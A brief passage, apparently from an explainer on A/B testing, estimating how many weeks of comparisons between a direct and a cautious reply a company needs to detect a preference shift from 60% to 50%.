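The company can likewise keep testing the losing option. If it compares the direct reply with the cautious one only 20 times a week, it will need about ten weeks to have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of comparisons favoring the cautious reply has fallen from 60% back to 50%. With 100 comparisons a week, it will need about two weeks.
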